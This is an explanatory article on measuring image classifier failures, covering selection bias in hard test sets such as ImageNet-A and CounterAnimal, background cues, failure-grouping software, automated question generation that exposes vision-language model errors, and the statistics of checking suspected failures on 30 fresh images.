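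The researchers who built ImageNet-A started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students kept 80. Because only about one photograph in 1,000 was kept, a score on ImageNet-A does not estimate how often a classifier fails on dragonflies.

The two networks that did the filtering score zero by construction. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, although ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated the students' accuracy at about 90%. The failures therefore carried over almost completely to a new copy of the network, probably because the strict filter had removed most near misses. They carried over less well to other designs, with the deeper ResNet-152 scoring 6.1% and the vision transformer DeiT-base scoring 28.2%.

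Later models do far better. OpenAI reported a score of 77.1% for the largest version of CLIP in the 2021 paper that introduced it. In Volkov and colleagues' 2026 study of label errors, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 both gave the recorded label for about 3,017 of the photographs, so each scores at least 40% and probably much higher. Label errors may prevent any model from scoring much above 94%.

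### Why the model used for selection looks worse

Here is an invented example. Models A and B each classify the same 1,000 photographs, and each is right on 900.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

Suppose two equally accurate models, A and B, each misclassify 100 photographs from the same collection, and 40 of those photographs are the same. If researchers build a hard test set from A's 100 errors, A scores 0% on it and B scores 60%. If they use B's errors instead, the scores are reversed. The gap depends only on how many errors the models share. If they shared 90, the model that wasn't used to choose the photographs would score 10%.

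Models related to the one used to select the images are also at a disadvantage, because they share more of its errors. OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-101 scored 2.7%, more than 74 points below CLIP. Some of that gap must come from the selection, since the photographs were selected using two close relatives of the ResNet-101. But CLIP also led by about 40 points on ObjectNet, whose makers did not use a classifier's errors to choose pictures, so much of its advantage does not come from the selection.

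Selecting images can also hide real differences between models. AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, yet it scored 1.77% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as the new ResNet-50. The filter had removed nearly all the pictures that ResNet-50 would classify correctly and AlexNet would not.

Using several models for the selection, as was done with four for ImageNet-M, spreads the disadvantage among them. Another remedy is to build one set from each model's errors and test every model on all the sets. In the example, A and B would then come out equal.

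The photographs in ImageNet-A don't seem to share a single weakness that developers could fix. After Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the set, it classified less than 2% of the rest correctly. Training on stylised images, which had made networks more resistant to noise, raised accuracy by only 0.13 points.

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, the researchers suspected that some failures occurred because networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. But they had looked mainly at failures. To find out whether snow leads a network to answer "shovel", they would also need to know how often the network gives that answer for snowy photographs in general.

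### Cows on beaches and polar bears on grass

The example of classifiers missing cows on a beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which ran a few photographs through a commercial image-labelling service as an illustration. The main experiment used 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture automatically when an animal passes. The researchers trained networks on pictures from some locations and tested them at both those locations and new ones. The networks did very well at familiar locations and poorly at new ones, especially at naming the species. The test pictures were not selected for being misclassified, so these results are much stronger evidence than the cow photographs.

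Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, extended the idea to CLIP. They argued that earlier test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models and so might make CLIP look too robust. Their own set, CounterAnimal, contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes. Each animal appears on a common background and an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on snow and on grass. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a later study that uses the set, they removed poor and ambiguous pictures by hand.

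One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass, a drop of almost 27 points. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop of 15.0 points for a large CLIP model across the whole set. Wang and colleagues found drops in CLIP models with different designs and training data, but report that the backgrounds had "limited influence" on ImageNet-trained models. The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, concludes that the ImageNet models are more robust.

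However, the researchers chose each animal's pair of backgrounds because a CLIP model did much worse on one than on the other. CounterAnimal was therefore selected using CLIP's errors, as ImageNet-A was selected using ResNet-50's. Other CLIP models also show the drop, so it isn't peculiar to one of them, but CLIP models probably share many errors, as the two generations of ResNet-50 did. The comparison with ImageNet models would be fairer if researchers also chose background pairs with an ImageNet model, then tested both kinds of model on both sets. The test should use new photographs, since some of the chosen pairs may have shown a large drop partly by chance.

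### How much of the drop is due to the background?

The photographs with uncommon backgrounds might also be harder for other reasons. For example, a polar bear on grass could be further away or partly hidden. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. If the background were the only cause, CLIP would then do equally well on both halves of the set. Instead, the gap between them fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained.

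They had used the correct label to choose the cut-out containing the animal, which a real system couldn't do. But the gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when they chose the cut-out without the label. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that sees the whole picture but receives the animal's outline as a guide. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the background as the cause, because the model could still use the background.

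Harder photographs can explain why CLIP's accuracy drops, but they don't by themselves explain why the accuracy of ImageNet models drops less on the same photographs. That difference could come from the models or from using CLIP to choose the backgrounds.

Testing the same birds on different backgrounds avoids the problem of some photographs being harder than others. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto scenes of water or land. CLIP classified 88.3% of the waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was more accurate when either kind of bird appeared in its usual surroundings, so it uses the background as a cue, even if the effect is smaller than CounterAnimal suggests.

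*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) applies the same principle to more classes. It places 33 classes of objects and animals, from chimpanzees to dishwashers, on the same set of generated backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert. The pairings of class and background do not depend on any model's errors, though generated images can contain artefacts.

Contrary to CounterAnimal's results, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers. Its test included 50 cues that earlier researchers had identified as peculiar to a dataset, which may have favored models trained on other images. Which kind of model does better therefore seems to depend partly on where the researchers looked for cues.

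Different models share many weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much 89 models depended on spurious cues in each class. For a typical pair of models, the correlation across classes was 0.69, so one model's results account for about half of the variation in the other's (0.69² = 0.48). An engineer who finds that a background matters for one model therefore has good reason to test it on a second, but can't assume it will matter there too.

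### Software that groups failures

Instead of guessing causes from a few pictures, an engineer can use software to look for patterns across thousands of errors. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, developed a method that also describes the pattern in words. It works on one class at a time:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it was not trained on, and record which ones it gets right.
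2. Use CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, x.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict from x whether the model was right. It learns weights w and a constant b, and computes the score w · x + b.
4. Inspect the images with the lowest scores, which the simple classifier considers most likely to be errors.
5. Compare possible captions with the direction w to find the one that best describes those images.

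If r is CLIP's list of numbers for a general caption such as "a photo of a cat", and c is its list for a more detailed one such as "a photo of a white cat on grass", the method computes

w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

Subtracting r leaves only what the extra words add. The caption with the lowest value describes the hardest images.

The researchers first tested the method on patterns they had planted. In one test, they trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using mostly old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images used to check the model, but 89% of those the method flagged as errors. In another test, they removed many of the training images for one subclass in each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes. The lowest-scoring caption named the reduced subclass in 80% of the broad classes.

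On ImageNet, where no failures had been planted, the method suggested that a model had trouble with red wolves of certain colours and that its predictions for tench depended on whether a person was holding the fish. To check the captions, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues used CLIP to find the test images closest to each one. The model was less accurate on images near the "hard" captions. This supports the claim that these groups are difficult, but not that the properties in the captions cause the difficulty. A white cat on grass might be hard to classify because of its colour, the grass, or something else the pictures share.

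The same question arises with the chest X-rays that the researchers examined. Their model looked for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among X-rays without effusion, the software mostly flagged those taken from the front (AP), which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand. These made up 38.2% of the X-rays without effusion and 55.4% of the model's errors on them. Since the model was wrong on 12.6% of these X-rays overall, its error rates were

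AP: 0.126 × 0.554 / 0.382 = 18.3%

other: 0.126 × 0.446 / 0.618 = 9.1%

The model gave false alarms twice as often on AP images. It may have learned to associate the AP position with illness, but AP images also tend to be less clear. Finding the cause would require separating position from image quality, for example by blurring some of the clearer X-rays to match.

The method can also choose only among captions that someone has supplied. It finds one main pattern per class, so it could miss a second cause of errors.

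### Do people draw the right conclusions from the groups?

Many grouping algorithms produce only groups of images and leave people to work out what the images in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hypotheses people form from such groups are correct. Its 15 participants were shown 40 groups from two leading algorithms and proposed hypotheses about the kinds of image on which an object-detection model did badly.

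The algorithms helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but participants struggled to form correct hypotheses from the groups of failures. The study had only 15 participants and one detection task, so it can't establish how often engineers in general would be right. Its results do show that a group of similar-looking failures, like a bright region on a heatmap, doesn't by itself explain why a model fails.

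One reason is that people can't judge a cause from failures alone. If every failure in a group shows a kitchen, kitchens look like the problem, even if the model succeeds on most other kitchen images. In the X-ray case, AP images made up 55.4% of the errors, which was informative only because they were known to make up 38.2% of all the images.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaVision, which lets a user test a suspected weakness on new images. The user describes a kind of image in words, and CLIP retrieves matches from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images. The user marks whether the tested model is right on a few of them. AdaVision then searches for more images like the failures, and the user can refine the description. When a search stops producing anything new, the language model GPT-3 suggests other descriptions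 to try.

In the researchers' user studies, participants found groups of pictures on which the models failed two to three times as often as on groups found automatically. Training the models further on the pictures participants found also reduced failures on new pictures of the same kind, without lowering ordinary accuracy. This is good evidence that many of the groups reflected systematic failures.

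Pictures found during the search would overstate the failure rate, because each round looks for more failures. A better estimate comes from fixing a description first, then drawing new pictures that fit it without favouring any that resemble earlier failures. Retrieval with CLIP can also miss some of the hardest cases. If CLIP doesn't recognise the cow in a picture of a cow on a beach, a search for cows on beaches may not return that picture.

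### Training a model to find failures

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for failures. They trained a vision-language model to write questions about photographs that would lead another model, the target, to answer wrongly. A third, larger model checked whether each question was clear and could be answered from the photograph, and whether the target's answer was right.

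The questioner learned by trial and error from a reward. Leaving out scaling constants, the reward for a question was

(d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the target's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of d₁ is higher when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and d₂ is higher when its opening words are less common. A valid question that the target got wrong therefore earned more if it was also new.

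The researchers used 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, served as both questioner and target. With a trained questioner, the target got 47.58% of the valid questions wrong, compared with 32.20% with an untrained questioner and 39.89% with the best method that did not use this kind of training. When the researchers removed both rewards for variety, the error rate rose to 66.70%, but the questioner kept reusing a few types of question, such as "How many". A higher error rate therefore doesn't always mean a search has found more kinds of failure.

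Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the final results. Crowd workers agreed with 80% of its decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of its decisions about whether an answer was wrong. If the workers were right in every disagreement, and the judge's errors all went in the same direction, the measured failure rate could be off by as much as 25 points. The comparison between methods is more reliable because the same judge scored them all, but a questioner trained to elicit wrong answers might also produce more questions that are hard to judge.

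The researchers also trained questioners against larger targets. The table shows the share of valid questions each target answered wrongly when the questioner had three billion parameters.

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 47.6% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
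| Noticing fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |

Questions about signs and logos remained difficult for the newest of the three models, but the other two weaknesses in the table had mostly disappeared. A list of failures compiled for one model can therefore be partly out of date for the next. However, the models did not all answer the same questions, because each questioner adapted to the model it was testing. All three are also small models from one family, so these rates can't be applied to the largest commercial models of 2026.

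A stronger questioner, with seven billion parameters, raised the newest model's failure rate from 29.4% to 39.0%. These figures depend on how well the questioner finds difficult questions as well as how weak the target model is, and neither is the rate users would encounter with ordinary questions. Testing the discovered weaknesses on photographs outside the original 1,000 would show whether they are general.

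### What 30 fresh images can show

Whether a person or a program finds a suspected failure, someone can check it on a modest number of fresh images. They should first write down which images count and what answer would be wrong, then collect images that fit the description without looking at the model's answers. Suppose they collect 30. If the model's true failure rate on such images is p, the probability of exactly k failures is

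P(k) = C(30, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(30 − k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 30. An exact 95% interval leaves out failure rates so low that they would produce at least the observed number of failures less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that they would produce no more than that number less than 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit comes from (1 − p)^30 = 0.025, which gives p = 11.6%.

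| Failures in 30 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 2.1% to 26.5% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 17.3% to 52.8% |

Suppose the model has an overall error rate of 10%. If it fails on none of 30 new images of the suspected kind, an engineer who expected it to fail on half of them can drop that suspicion, but the failure rate could still be 5%. Three failures are inconclusive, because the true rate could be well below 10% or above 20%. Ten failures are good evidence that the model does worse on these images than on others, though the exact rate remains uncertain.

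These intervals are valid only if the engineer had one suspicion and tested it once. If a program divides a test set into 20 groups of 30 images, and the true failure rate is 10% in every group, the probability that at least one group has six or more failures is 78%. An engineer who looked only at the worst group would probably see a failure rate of at least 20% and might invent a reason for it. On 30 new images of the same kind, the model would fail on about three.

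If a model fails on 10 of 30 photographs of cows on beaches, the beach may not be the cause. Testing this requires comparable photographs of cows in pastures. If the background made no difference and the model failed on 3 of 30 pasture photographs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With 20 failures in 60 beach photographs and 6 in 60 pasture photographs, the probability would be below 1%.

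Editing the same 30 cows onto both backgrounds gives stronger evidence from fewer pictures. Suppose the model again misses 10 cows on the beach and 3 in the pasture, and those 3 are among the 10. Then 7 cows are missed only on the beach, and none only in the pasture. If the background made no difference, the probability that all 7 would be missed on the same background would be 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%. The edits should look equally natural on both backgrounds.

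The 30 beach photographs are also a fair test of other models, because nobody chose them based on any model's errors. If a second model classifies all 30 correctly, its failure rate on such photographs is probably below 11.6%, while the first model's is probably above 17.3%. The failure would then be real for the first model but would not have carried over to the second at a similar rate.
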